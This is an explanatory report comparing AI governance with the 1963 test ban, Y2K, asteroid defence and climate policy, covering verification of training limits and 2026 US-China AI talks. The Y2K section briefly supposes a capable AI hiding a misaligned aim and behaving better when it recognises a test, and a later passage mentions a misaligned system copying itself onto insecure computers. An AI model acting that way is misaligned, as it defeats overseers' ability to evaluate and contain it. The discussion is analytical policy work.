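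The 1963 negotiators asked for much less. Neither side had to surrender a weapon, reveal a secret or admit an inspector. The Soviets had also built their own hydrogen bombs by then, so a limit would no longer keep them behind the United States.

The 1946 plan failed even though the world had just seen what a nuclear bomb does to a city, so a vivid warning is not enough. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency writing for RWTH Aachen, calls it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They took more than a decade to create the first international nuclear authority, and they adopted the controls that states would accept rather than the most foolproof ones.

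### Carrying the comparison to AI

Critics of the nuclear analogy usually have the Baruch Plan or the atomic energy agency in mind, and their objections are weaker against a test ban. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that AI differs from nuclear weapons more than it resembles them. They add to the usual objections by arguing that models are getting much cheaper and that nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it. But they estimate that the United States and China control more than two thirds of the world's computing power, and they want the two countries to negotiate. They would restrict how states use AI instead of trying to contain the technology.

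Klyman and Piliero use the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, as one of their models. It regulated how closely the two navies' ships could approach each other and required warning of dangerous manoeuvres, but it didn't limit which ships either navy could build. Klyman and Piliero suggest that governments could similarly notify each other of dangerous AI incidents or of the start of a large training run.

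They also want rivals to share safety technology, as the Americans did when they told the Soviets about electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead. Other work in Hatz's review gives reasons for caution. Ding, in a history of nuclear safety cooperation, finds that complex safety technology is hard to share without trust, because each side has to expose sensitive information. Stafford and colleagues model a technology race and find that investing in safety can raise the total risk if it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. In their model, the race is especially dangerous when the competitors are close together.

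Nuclear strategists have also inspired proposals that don't rely on agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage could deter any state from trying to dominate through superintelligence, much as the threat of retaliation deterred nuclear attack. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would instead have leading states regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI and withhold chips from countries that refuse to join. This plan is closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty than to the test ban, and is open to the same objection that it creates a club of privileged states.

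The weak point of the test-ban comparison is that training an AI model produces nothing like the fallout that revealed atmospheric nuclear tests to every country downwind. Training uses electricity and gives off heat, but both look much the same whether or not the resulting model is harmless.

### What inspectors would have to check

If the United States and China agreed that nobody could train a model above a certain size without passing safety tests, each would want to know where the other keeps its AI chips, what those chips are computing and whether it has more elsewhere.

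Chips are a good place for inspectors to start because each one can do only a limited amount of computation. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month. By counting the chips at a site, an inspector can therefore work out the largest model it could have trained in a given time. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts before cooling, and a hundred thousand draw about 70. Satellites and electricity records can reveal a site of that larger size.

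Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, since a data centre that trains a new model looks from outside like one that answers customers' questions. Researchers have proposed checking a developer's training records by repeating some of the training. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of each copy, which commits the developer to that version without revealing it. The inspector later picks a stretch of the training at random, and a secure computer that both sides trust repeats it and compares the result with the fingerprint from the end of that stretch. The inspector learns whether the records are accurate without taking the model away. The records have to account for nearly all of the chips' capacity, or the developer could use the unrecorded capacity for forbidden training.

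Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that states will try hard to cheat and still find that inspectors could verify many agreements without speculative new technology. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent methods. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. A state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six. But many of the devices do not exist yet, and nobody has tested any of them against a determined government.

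This is roughly where the test ban stood in August 1958, when experts had agreed that a system could work and had not yet seen the data that undermined it. The counterpart to Latter's cavity in AI is that engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a limit that catches every dangerous model this year may miss some next year. Scher and colleagues (2025) therefore set very low limits in their draft treaty to prevent superintelligence. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. At the speed used above, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors would then have to keep track of thousands of small sites as well as a few hundred large ones.

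The Soviet objection to inspectors also has a counterpart in AI. The Chinese government would suspect that a monitoring device inside an American chip was a backdoor, and in July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the same suspicion about one of its chips. American companies would worry that inspectors might steal their models.

### The channel of September 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed on something closer to the hotline than to the test ban. Officials held the first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States in September, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi then met in Washington. The White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI (The New Indian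 Express, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

A smaller version of the Cuban missile crisis may have helped prompt the channel. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the talks, retells a CNN report of 18 September about an AI chatbot used by American military intelligence. In the spring, the chatbot produced a report that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. The trade talks that produced the channel began two days after the story came out, but neither government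 has connected the talks to the incident, and the timing alone doesn't prove a link.

At the end of September, Huxiu reported that the channel was still only a concept and that the two sides disagreed over who decides what counts as a serious threat. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, listed what the next round would have to settle, including which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a side fails to report one. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statements about who would staff the channel.

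The White House had promised another round of the dialogue by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the same day that technical talks had taken place but that he had nothing to announce, according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

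Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether their officials also held the promised AI dialogue. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece published five days later, still described it as scheduled for November. Bessent reported a different result of the trip in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, and that this would not affect the competition between them. Disputes over chip exports continued, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

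The channel deserves some credit, since the hotline came weeks before the test ban and both were responses to the same scare, but a hotline doesn't impose any limits. As Caixin points out, incident reports help only after something has gone wrong, and the natural next subject is what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

### A partial ban for AI

The agreement about military decisions is as modest as the 1963 treaty but lacks its main strength, which was that violations could be detected. Air samples could expose a secret atmospheric test, whereas nobody outside a command post can tell whether an officer considered the computer's advice or just clicked "approve".

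A ban on releasing powerful models that have not passed agreed safety tests would be a closer equivalent. Releases are public, so neither side would need inspectors to see what the other's companies were selling or publishing. The ban would also deal with harms that voters notice, such as a chatbot that helps criminals attack a hospital. Developers could keep training and using stronger models internally, as the superpowers kept testing underground.

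Such a ban would do more to prevent misuse than the test ban did to prevent nuclear war. The test ban removed fallout, a by-product of the arms race, but left every warhead in place. Most criminals can only misuse a model they can get hold of, so keeping an unsafe one off the market removes some of the danger itself. This would matter most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their trained parameters and they can't be recalled afterwards.

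It would do much less about loss of control. A misaligned model could cause damage before any customer had used it. Companies would also have a reason to keep their best systems in-house for longer, where they could use them to build the next ones. The public would see fewer accidents while unreleased systems became more capable, and it might lose interest, as Boyer says Americans did after 1963.

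A limit on training would address that danger directly, but it would require inspections, the issue that blocked a full test ban. Campaigners for a training limit could still accept a ban on release as a first step, provided the same agreement started the chip counts and trial inspections that a training limit would need. The 1963 treaty included no comparable steps toward a full test ban. Its preamble promised further talks on ending all tests, but the signatories kept testing underground for nearly three decades.

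## The case for treating AI like the Year 2000 computer problem

Firms and public offices spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers for the year 2000, though no treaty required it. They did so largely because a failure would have disrupted their own operations first. If the danger from AI gives organizations the same incentive, the world could avoid a catastrophe without the kind of agreement between rivals that a nuclear test ban needs.

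On this view, an AI system that pursues the wrong aims is a faulty product. A bank can't use software that sends money to the wrong accounts, and the developer can't keep selling it. As firms hand more of their work to AI, such faults will cost them more, so they will pay more to remove them. Auditors and courts will push slower firms to do the same, and the tools engineers build for the first repairs will make later ones cheap.

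No prominent researcher seems to defend this argument in full. The closest is *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a LessWrong forum post by a software maintenance specialist. It presents Y2K as a success in global coordination that the world should repeat with AI, but it doesn't claim that self-interest would be enough. Opinion writers tend to be more dismissive. *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective* (Smith, 2026) and *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids* (Willies, 2026) come from opposite ends of American politics, but both call the alarm about AI a "scare". Willies grants that the computer bug was real but thinks that fear of it set off a spending frenzy, which is now being repeated with AI.

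### The missing century

Someone born in 1960 turned 40 in 2000. A program that stored only the last two digits of each year would subtract 60 from 00 and get −60. If it had no place for a minus sign, it would record the person's age as 60. The same kind of error occurred before 2000 with people who were over 100. In 1992 an infant class in Winona, Minnesota, invited 104-year-old Mary Bandar to join, because her birth year was stored as "88" and subtracting 88 from 92 gave her age as 4.

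Comparisons between dates went wrong too. A credit card that expired in 2000 carried the year 00, which is lower than 97, so a shop's card machine in 1997 could reject it as expired. About a tenth of Visa's machines did this, according to Martyn Thomas, who led the international Y2K work of the consulting firm Deloitte (*What Really Happened in Y2K?*, 2017).

Leaving out the century once made sense. Early programmers kept their data on punched cards with room for 80 characters, and computer storage was expensive. Alan Greenspan, who wrote such programs before he ran the US Federal Reserve, said he had been proud of the space he saved and never imagined that the programs would last more than a few years. Storage later became cheap, but programmers interviewed by Columbia Engineering recalled that many early databases copied the layout of the cards, and new programs then had to read the old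 data. The clocks of personal computers and the controllers that run factory equipment also used two-digit years.

Engineers had three main ways to repair a system. They could rewrite every year with four digits, which was the most reliable and most expensive method. They could replace the whole system. Or they could use "windowing", which left the data alone and told the program to read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Windowing was cheap, but it only postponed the problem, and connected systems had to use the same cut-off year.

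Anyone could find out what would happen to an unrepaired system by setting its clock forward. Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in 1997. The security system stopped letting anyone in or out, and the time clocks used for payroll failed. When a Swedish nuclear utility did the same in 1998, a reactor's computers could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down.

### Who paid and who pushed

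Nobody agreed on a method for counting the cost, so the estimates vary widely. Most of those below come from *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. The worldwide figure for private spending comes from the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a small office that the World Bank funded under United Nations auspices.

| What the estimate covers | US dollars | Who made it |
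|---|---|---|
| US federal government | 8.34 billion | Office of Management and Budget |
| US government and business | about 100 billion | Commerce Department |
| United States | 134 billion | International Data Corporation |
| United States | 150–225 billion | Gartner Group |
| World, private sector | 200 billion | International Y2K Cooperation Center |
| World | 320 billion | International Data Corporation |
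| World | 500 billion | a *Newsweek* journalist |

The Commerce Department put the cost of the Year 2000 problem at $365 per American, according to Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999). Gartner, which sold advice on the problem, gave the highest figure for the United States.

Auditors, regulators and Visa added to companies' own incentives to prepare for Y2K. By 1997 most audit firms had warned their clients to get critical systems certified, because auditors could not otherwise approve the accounts of a company that might stop working in 2000. The Securities and Exchange Commission reminded companies that fraud laws covered their statements to investors about Y2K, and it took action against brokers who failed to report how ready they were. Visa prepared to fine banks whose systems still could not handle the new cards.

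Congress mostly removed legal obstacles to fixing the problem. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 limited the liability of companies that shared information about their systems in good faith, and eased their worry that sharing it with competitors would break antitrust law. The Y2K Act of July 1999 discouraged frivolous lawsuits and encouraged companies to fix faults before going to court over them. Neither law required repairs. The Senate committee thought regulation was impractical in the time available, except in industries such as finance that were already closely supervised.

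International coordination started late. About 120 countries sent delegates to the first United Nations meeting on the Year 2000 problem in December 1998, and John Koskinen, who ran the American effort, said that probably half of them "weren't sure why they were there". More than 170 countries attended a second meeting in June 1999, and nearly all had begun serious national programmes by then. The Cooperation Center, which opened between the two meetings, mainly passed on information about what worked. Rich countries and international agencies gave poorer ones more than $100 million in direct help, and the World Bank lent another $169 million.

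### What failed

The date passed with hundreds of reported faults and no major disaster. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250, the charge for keeping a film for a hundred years. A faulty Y2K repair left American military intelligence unable to process its satellite data for two and a half hours.

The most serious harm on Thomas's list emerged later. From January 2000, a computer system used in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, which affect the estimated risk of Down's syndrome. More than 150 women got wrong results, and the hospitals told some who should have been classed as high-risk that they needed no further tests.

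### Whether the money was necessary

Nobody knew beforehand how bad the failures would be. In *Year 2000 Recession?*, Yardeni (1998) put the chance of a severe recession at 60% and admitted there was "nothing scientific" about the number. In February 1999, after ten hearings, the Senate committee wrote that the data needed for a prediction did not exist.

The economist John Quiggin argued at the time that the danger was exaggerated, and he later made the fullest case for that view. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he points to places that made few preparations and still avoided serious disruption. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the British and American authorities expected trouble there. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. Many of America's 23 million small businesses were unprepared, yet they reopened in January with few problems. Quiggin concludes that most organisations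 should have waited and repaired whatever broke, as they did with other bugs. He makes an exception for critical systems that have to run continuously.

Defenders of the spending reply that the late starters benefited from other people's work. Early estimates put repairs at $1 to $2 per line of code, but automated tools cut the cost to a few cents. Software suppliers corrected their products for all their customers at once, and multinational companies repaired their foreign branches. Late starters also knew by then which kinds of equipment they could ignore. Italy also spent money of its own, about $97 per telephone line in 1999, compared with $195 in the United States. Telephone lines are a rough stand-in for how many computers a country had, and the comparison understates the difference in total spending because American firms had already spent heavily before 1999.

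Quiggin asks why Australia, which spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, didn't also wait for cheap American tools. That is a fair question for Australia, but not every country could have waited, because somebody had to pay for the tools first.

The dispute is easier to settle for particular kinds of system than for the whole programme. Large payroll, banking and benefit systems constantly calculated with dates, and tests showed that many would have failed. In late 1998, forecasters expected 2–3% of the chips inside lifts and other equipment to fail, but by the end of 1999 test results suggested that about one in 100,000 would. In a later essay, *Y2K: Apocalypse averted or pointless panic?*, Quiggin recalls official advice to check whether office microwave ovens were compliant. Programmers, including one who had worked on software for medical laboratories, replied under the essay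 that they had found real faults, and the two sides can both be right because they were looking at different machines.

### Why successful prevention looks like a false alarm

*The last word on Y2K* (Arthur, 2000) contains a parable in which a German town hires rat preventers before the year 1000. No rats come, and the city fathers complain about the money they spent on rats that never existed.

The quiet New Year's Day of 2000 doesn't show whether the Y2K problem was serious. The day would have been quiet if engineers had repaired a serious fault, and also if the fault had never been serious. Someone who considered these explanations equally likely should still do so after seeing the quiet day. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as a comparison with people who took no precautions or a test on a system before its repair. Y2K supplied both kinds, and they seemed to conflict because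 the people who took the fewest precautions often had the simplest systems.

Hardly anyone later studied the question. Australia's official account of its programme ran to 17 pages and did not weigh costs against benefits. Companies had no reason to publicise faults they had quietly fixed. Quiggin adds that the incentives had favoured spending from the start. A manager who recommended waiting would be blamed for any failure, especially in countries where customers readily sue, while one who overspent could say the spending had worked.

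Thomas complains that people now cite Y2K as a reason to ignore expert warnings about climate change. AI safety work could have the same effect. If developers prevent a disaster, many voters will conclude that there was never going to be one, and they may stop supporting the work that prevented it. The argument that precautions prevented a disaster is also easy to abuse, because anyone who predicts a catastrophe can make it when none happens. AI developers could reduce both problems by publishing what their models did before safety training and which dangerous actions their safeguards stopped.

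### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Everyone working on Y2K knew when they had to finish. Managers could budget around the date and end the consultants' contracts after it. Jonathan Blessing, who prepared the BBC's American offices for the date change, contrasts this with AI in *Every Day is Y2K*: "There will be no midnight." Developers can keep postponing safety work because no particular day makes it urgent, and each new model brings the problem back.

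The Year 2000 fault, storing years as two digits, was also simple enough to explain in a sentence, although finding every instance was tedious. Misalignment has no equivalent fault that developers can find in a model's parameters and correct, and their training methods may only teach the model to hide its faulty aim. Setting the clock forward was a good test because a payroll program could not recognise the test and behave better for it, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system might.

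Whether firms will act unprompted depends most on who gets hurt. A bank that neglected Y2K risked losing its own ability to trade, though some of the harm fell on others, as the pregnant women found. With AI, the harm to others could far exceed the developer's own losses. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. Removing that risk is worth $100 billion to the world, but only about $5 billion to the developer's owners, who can't lose more than the company. They would refuse to pay $20 billion for a safeguard that removed the risk, even though it would be worth far more than that to the world. Competition also reverses the incentives that Quiggin describes, since a developer that delays a release for safety loses customers immediately, whether or not the danger was real.

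Ordinary product failures fit the Y2K model much better. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files or invents a refund policy, the customer complains and the seller has a reason to fix the fault.

The comparison also fits software security, where it does have serious advocates. *Y2K 2.0* (Dash, 2026) describes AI tools finding grave flaws in widely used software almost daily. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, agrees that this is a Y2K-level moment. Programmers know how to repair most of these flaws, but it is hard to get every hospital and power company to install the repairs before criminals exploit the flaws. The Alliance wants governments to put national resources behind the work, as they did for Y2K. In *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"*, it urges firms to share warnings and coordinate through their industries' security groups. Unlike the programmers who fixed Y2K, these defenders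 face attackers who search for any flaws they miss.

A repair programme of this kind would also reduce some of the larger dangers. Criminals would find it harder to shut down a power grid with AI's help, and a misaligned system would have fewer insecure computers to copy itself to. But the programme would not protect against an engineered pathogen or correct the misaligned system's aims.

Firms will probably handle the remaining faults as Quiggin recommends, by waiting for something to break. That is reasonable while AI failures are small and reversible. But Quiggin's exception for critical systems applies to any AI system so powerful that nobody could switch it off after the first serious failure.

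## Asteroid defence as a contrast with AI

Societies cannot wait for a large asteroid to hit before they prepare, because the first impact could kill billions of people. American politicians accepted this in the 1990s, although nobody alive had seen such an impact and hardly anyone was demanding protection. George Brown, who chaired the science committee of the House of Representatives, wanted a search for asteroids even though he conceded in 1993 that none had ever killed any of the members' "friends, relatives, or constituents" (Morrison, 1999, *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown*).

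Asteroid defence is an appealing example for people who want governments to act on AI before it has caused a disaster, because it shows that governments will sometimes act on a calculation, without public anger to push them. But nobody owns asteroids, which made the politics far easier than they are for AI.

### From a layer of clay to a search

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two chemists reported that a thin layer of clay from the end of the age of dinosaurs contained far more iridium than expected. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. They proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide had hit the Earth, and that dust from the impact had blocked sunlight and caused the mass extinction.

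Researchers then began to ask what damage smaller, more frequent impacts could do. In March 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres wide missed the Earth by less than twice the distance to the Moon, and astronomers noticed it only after it had passed. A society of aerospace engineers raised the matter with the House science committee, which in 1990 told NASA to study how to find such objects and how to deflect them.

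The result was NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey*, published in 1992. It concentrated on asteroids and other objects more than a kilometre wide, roughly the size at which an impact could throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. It proposed six new telescopes, which would find over 90% of the threatening asteroids this large within two decades. The telescopes would cost $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run.

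In July 1994 the fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter, as astronomers had predicted a year earlier, and left dark scars that amateurs could see through small telescopes. The House committee promptly asked NASA to catalogue the large near-Earth objects within ten years. The comet provided much of the impetus for the search, according to Landis, Johnson and Fast in *NASA’s Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, but NASA took another four years to commit to it. In May 1998, between the releases of two Hollywood films about impacts, a NASA official promised a House hearing that the agency would find 90% of the objects over a kilometre across within a decade. He added that it had doubled its search budget to $3 million a year, according to *Asteroids* (1998), a summary of the hearing. NASA refurbished old telescopes instead of building new ones and reached the goal at the end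 of 2010, about two years late.

### What the search was worth

An astronomer who testified that day supplied the figures for judging whether the search was worth its price. Chapman (1998), in *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, told Congress that an asteroid about a mile wide hits the Earth once every few hundred thousand years and could kill billions. Suppose that such an impact happens once in 500,000 years and kills one billion people. The chance of one in the next century is then 1 in 5,000, and the expected loss is

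1/5,000 × 1,000,000,000 = 200,000 deaths.

The plan Chapman described would have cost about $60 million over 15 years. Deflecting an asteroid might cost another $10 billion, but the chance of having to do so is 1 in 5,000, which adds only $2 million to the expected cost. If the search and the deflection together prevented half of the expected deaths, they would cost $620 for each death prevented. American regulators were then accepting costs of several million dollars per death prevented. The search would still cost less than that per death prevented if the impact rate were a thousand times lower than Chapman thought.

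*The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (Morrison, 2002) compared the search for asteroids to fire insurance, which people buy although most houses never burn down. The same reasoning would justify spending much more on monitoring AI, because most published estimates of its risk are far above the 1 in 5,000 estimated for asteroids. But the asteroid estimate is based on observed craters and orbits, whereas the AI estimates are based largely on judgement.

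### Mandates without money

In 2005 Congress set NASA the harder goal of finding 90% of the objects over 140 metres, which could destroy a city, by 2020, but it provided no money for the work. For five years NASA went on spending less than $4 million a year on the search, which was less than its headquarters staff spent on travel (Dreier, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, 2019). By August 2025, five years after the deadline, astronomers had found 11,373 of these objects, or about 45%, and about 14,000 remained (NASA, *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025*, 2025). NASA hopes to finish the search with NEO Surveyor, a $1.2 billion space telescope due for launch by June 2028.

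The asteroid defence budget grew once asteroids became useful for other purposes. The Obama administration cancelled a programme to return astronauts to the Moon and chose an asteroid as their next destination, so NASA had to find a suitable one. Its search budget rose to $20 million in 2012 and $40 million in 2014. Congress then began to fund a deflection test before NASA had formally asked for one. Dreier suspects it did so because a laboratory in Maryland was running out of planetary missions to build.

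On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, breaking windows across the city and injuring about 1,500 people. Nobody had detected it beforehand because it approached from the direction of the Sun. The asteroid search budget doubled the following year. According to Dreier's *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years*, published by the Planetary Society, the White House had settled on the increase before the explosion, so it was not a response to this apparent warning shot. The article draws a general rule from this history: "External events drive policy. Internal events drive funding."

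Asteroid defence needed no mass movement because its early budgets fitted easily inside NASA's and no industry lobbied against them. A few persistent astronomers and a sympathetic committee chairman were enough to get the search started. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of Americans called monitoring asteroids a top priority for NASA, while 12% said the same of sending people to the Moon. But few Americans ever pressed for asteroid monitoring, which helps to explain why Congress could set a goal and leave it unfunded for years.

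### The DART test

On 26 September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed a 580-kilogram spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid 151 metres wide, at 6.1 kilometres per second. The mission cost a little over $300 million. NASA chose Dimorphos because it circles a larger asteroid, Didymos, which made the effect of the impact easy to measure. From Earth, the pair look like one point of light that dims slightly whenever one body passes in front of the other, so astronomers could time each orbit.

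The asteroid Dimorphos took 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit before NASA crashed a spacecraft into it. NASA had decided that a change of 73 seconds would count as success. The crash shortened the orbit by about 33 minutes, according to Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026). Most of the push came from debris, which flew back towards where the spacecraft had come from and drove the asteroid the other way, much as exhaust drives a rocket.

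The amount of debris depends on what an asteroid is made of, and the models had predicted a smaller deflection. Hera, a European spacecraft that reached the pair in late 2026, found Dimorphos tumbling, with a crater almost as wide as the asteroid itself, and hundreds of boulders drifting around both asteroids. Engineers trying to steer a dangerous asteroid would need to predict its response much better than these models did.

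DART doesn't show that anyone could stop an asteroid discovered late. The crash changed the speed of Dimorphos by about 2.7 millimetres per second. The same change along an asteroid's path around the Sun would shift its position by about 250 kilometres each year, including the effect of the altered length of its orbit. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, so the push might have to come 25 years before the impact. An asteroid a kilometre wide would have nearly 300 times the mass of Dimorphos, so the same crash would barely change its speed. Space officials also acknowledged in February that no spacecraft is standing by, according to The Washington Times (2026).

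### How a probability rises before it vanishes

A telescope in Chile first recorded 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, on 27 December 2024. By late January the chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1%, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network, which links observatories around the world, issues a formal warning. This was the network's first, according to the European Space Agency's notice *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025 and fell below 0.01% within a week.

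The estimated chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth can rise and then fall even though the asteroid's path hasn't changed. The first observations fix its orbit only roughly, so astronomers know only that it will be somewhere along a line through space on a given day. Suppose the line is a million kilometres long, every point on it is equally likely, and the Earth, 12,700 kilometres wide, lies across it. The chance of an impact is then about 1.3%. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3.2%. If the next observations shorten it again and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost zero. The estimate therefore often rises before an impact is ruled out, and it would be a mistake to assume that a rising estimate will keep rising.

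Officials handled this well. A group of space agencies that plans deflection missions met in Vienna and decided to wait for better data, and astronomers obtained emergency time on the James Webb Space Telescope. The asteroid still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon until Webb observed it again in February 2026. NASA now expects it to miss the lunar surface by 21,200 kilometres.

An earlier scare went much worse. In March 1998, newspapers around the world reported that an asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, and astronomers withdrew the warning the next day. Chapman told Congress that the data needed to rule out the impact had been online for more than two months, but the few astronomers with any funding to check such data had not had time to examine them properly.

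### Why AI is harder

Morrison told Congress that asteroids "do not alter their orbits capriciously". Astronomers in rival countries can each calculate where an asteroid will be in 2050 and get the same answer. Nobody can calculate an AI model's behaviour in that way. A finding that an asteroid is safe also stays valid much longer than the same finding about an AI model, because developers replace their models every few months.

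Nobody makes money from the danger of asteroids, and companies that hope to mine asteroids would benefit from a better catalogue of them. In AI, the abilities that worry safety researchers are often the ones customers pay for.

A country that refuses to look for asteroids gains no advantage over its rivals beyond the money it saves. Australia stopped its own search in 1996, and foreign astronomers could not persuade it to resume. NASA has funded over 98% of discoveries since 1998. This was unfair to American taxpayers, but the search still worked, because one willing country could protect everyone. The economist Scott Barrett uses asteroid defence in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) as an example of a global problem that a single best effort can solve. Restraint in AI, by contrast, needs nearly every frontier developer to take part, since any one that carries on could endanger all the others.

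Searching for asteroids doesn't make an impact more likely, but developing the means to deflect them could. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. With AI, even testing for dangers carries some risk. Testers who want to know whether a model could help to make a biological weapon have to get it to try, and they may discover ways around its safeguards that criminals could use.

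### A permanent watch

The part of asteroid defence that governments could copy for AI is a small, steadily funded public body that looks for danger even in years when nothing happens. According to The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*, NASA's historians compare planetary defence to weather forecasting, which few people object to.

Several governments already have something like a planetary defence programme for AI. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. The American equivalent was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Both test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, sometimes before release. The British institute has had a budget of about £66 million a year, which is more than NASA spent on planetary defence in any year before 2019. Congress allowed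 the American body up to $10 million in 2024.

The institutes' main disadvantage is limited access. Anyone may point a telescope at the sky, but both institutes began by testing only what developers agreed to show them, and neither could block a release. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and order its withdrawal from the European market.

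AI safety institutes are easier to disrupt than asteroid defence programmes. NASA has had a legal duty to search for asteroids since 2005. The law didn't protect the NEO Surveyor telescope from a proposed cut that delayed it by about two years, but it gave the telescope's supporters in Congress a legal duty to enforce. For 2026 Congress gave the telescope $300 million, more than the White House had requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. The US AI Safety Institute started without a law of its own, and the next administration changed its name and priorities within six months of taking office.

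The asteroid network had also set its 1% threshold in advance, so nobody had to argue in January 2025 about whether 2024 YR4 deserved a warning. AI institutes could likewise publish which test results would lead them to alert other governments, and name the outside experts who would check those results first. The false alarm of 1998 suggests they should also pay for enough people to do the checking.

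Astronomers who announce a dangerous asteroid face no opposition, but when an institute reports a dangerous AI model, a company may lose its best product and a government its lead over a rival. Someone other than the institute therefore needs the legal power to act on the report. Governments can fund monitoring before they decide who should have that power. NASA began searching for dangerous asteroids 24 years before the DART mission showed that a spacecraft could move one.

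## The case that AI will follow the path of climate change

By 1992 scientists broadly agreed that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet. They had a public record of carbon dioxide (CO₂) in the air going back to 1958, and governments had just signed a treaty on the problem. Yearly CO₂ emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by about two thirds.

This is discouraging for people who want governments to limit advanced AI, because much of their effort goes into seeking the same things: scientific agreement, a trusted measurement and a treaty. A pessimist can accept that they will get all three and still expect AI companies to carry on developing it. On this view, warnings don't stop a technology when the whole economy uses it, powerful firms get rich from it and no country wants to give it up first. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for limits on AI, drew the parallel in a 2023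 essay for TIME. Its title alluded to *Don't Look Up*, a satire about climate change in which politicians ignore an approaching comet.

### Forty-seven years of warnings

In 1979 nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney reviewed the early climate models for the US National Academy of Sciences. They estimated that doubling the CO₂ in the air would eventually warm the Earth by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The foreword to their report warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". The best estimate in 2021 was still 3°C, with a narrower range, so governments can't say that the science kept changing.

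On 23 June 1988, James Hansen of NASA told a Senate committee that he was 99% sure the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. A week later, a conference of scientists and officials in Toronto called for a 20% cut in CO₂ emissions by 2005. The United Nations founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that year to review the evidence for governments, but by 2005 emissions had risen by about a third.

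The climate convention of 1992 committed its members to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not specify how much warming was dangerous. Rich countries agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but the target was not binding.

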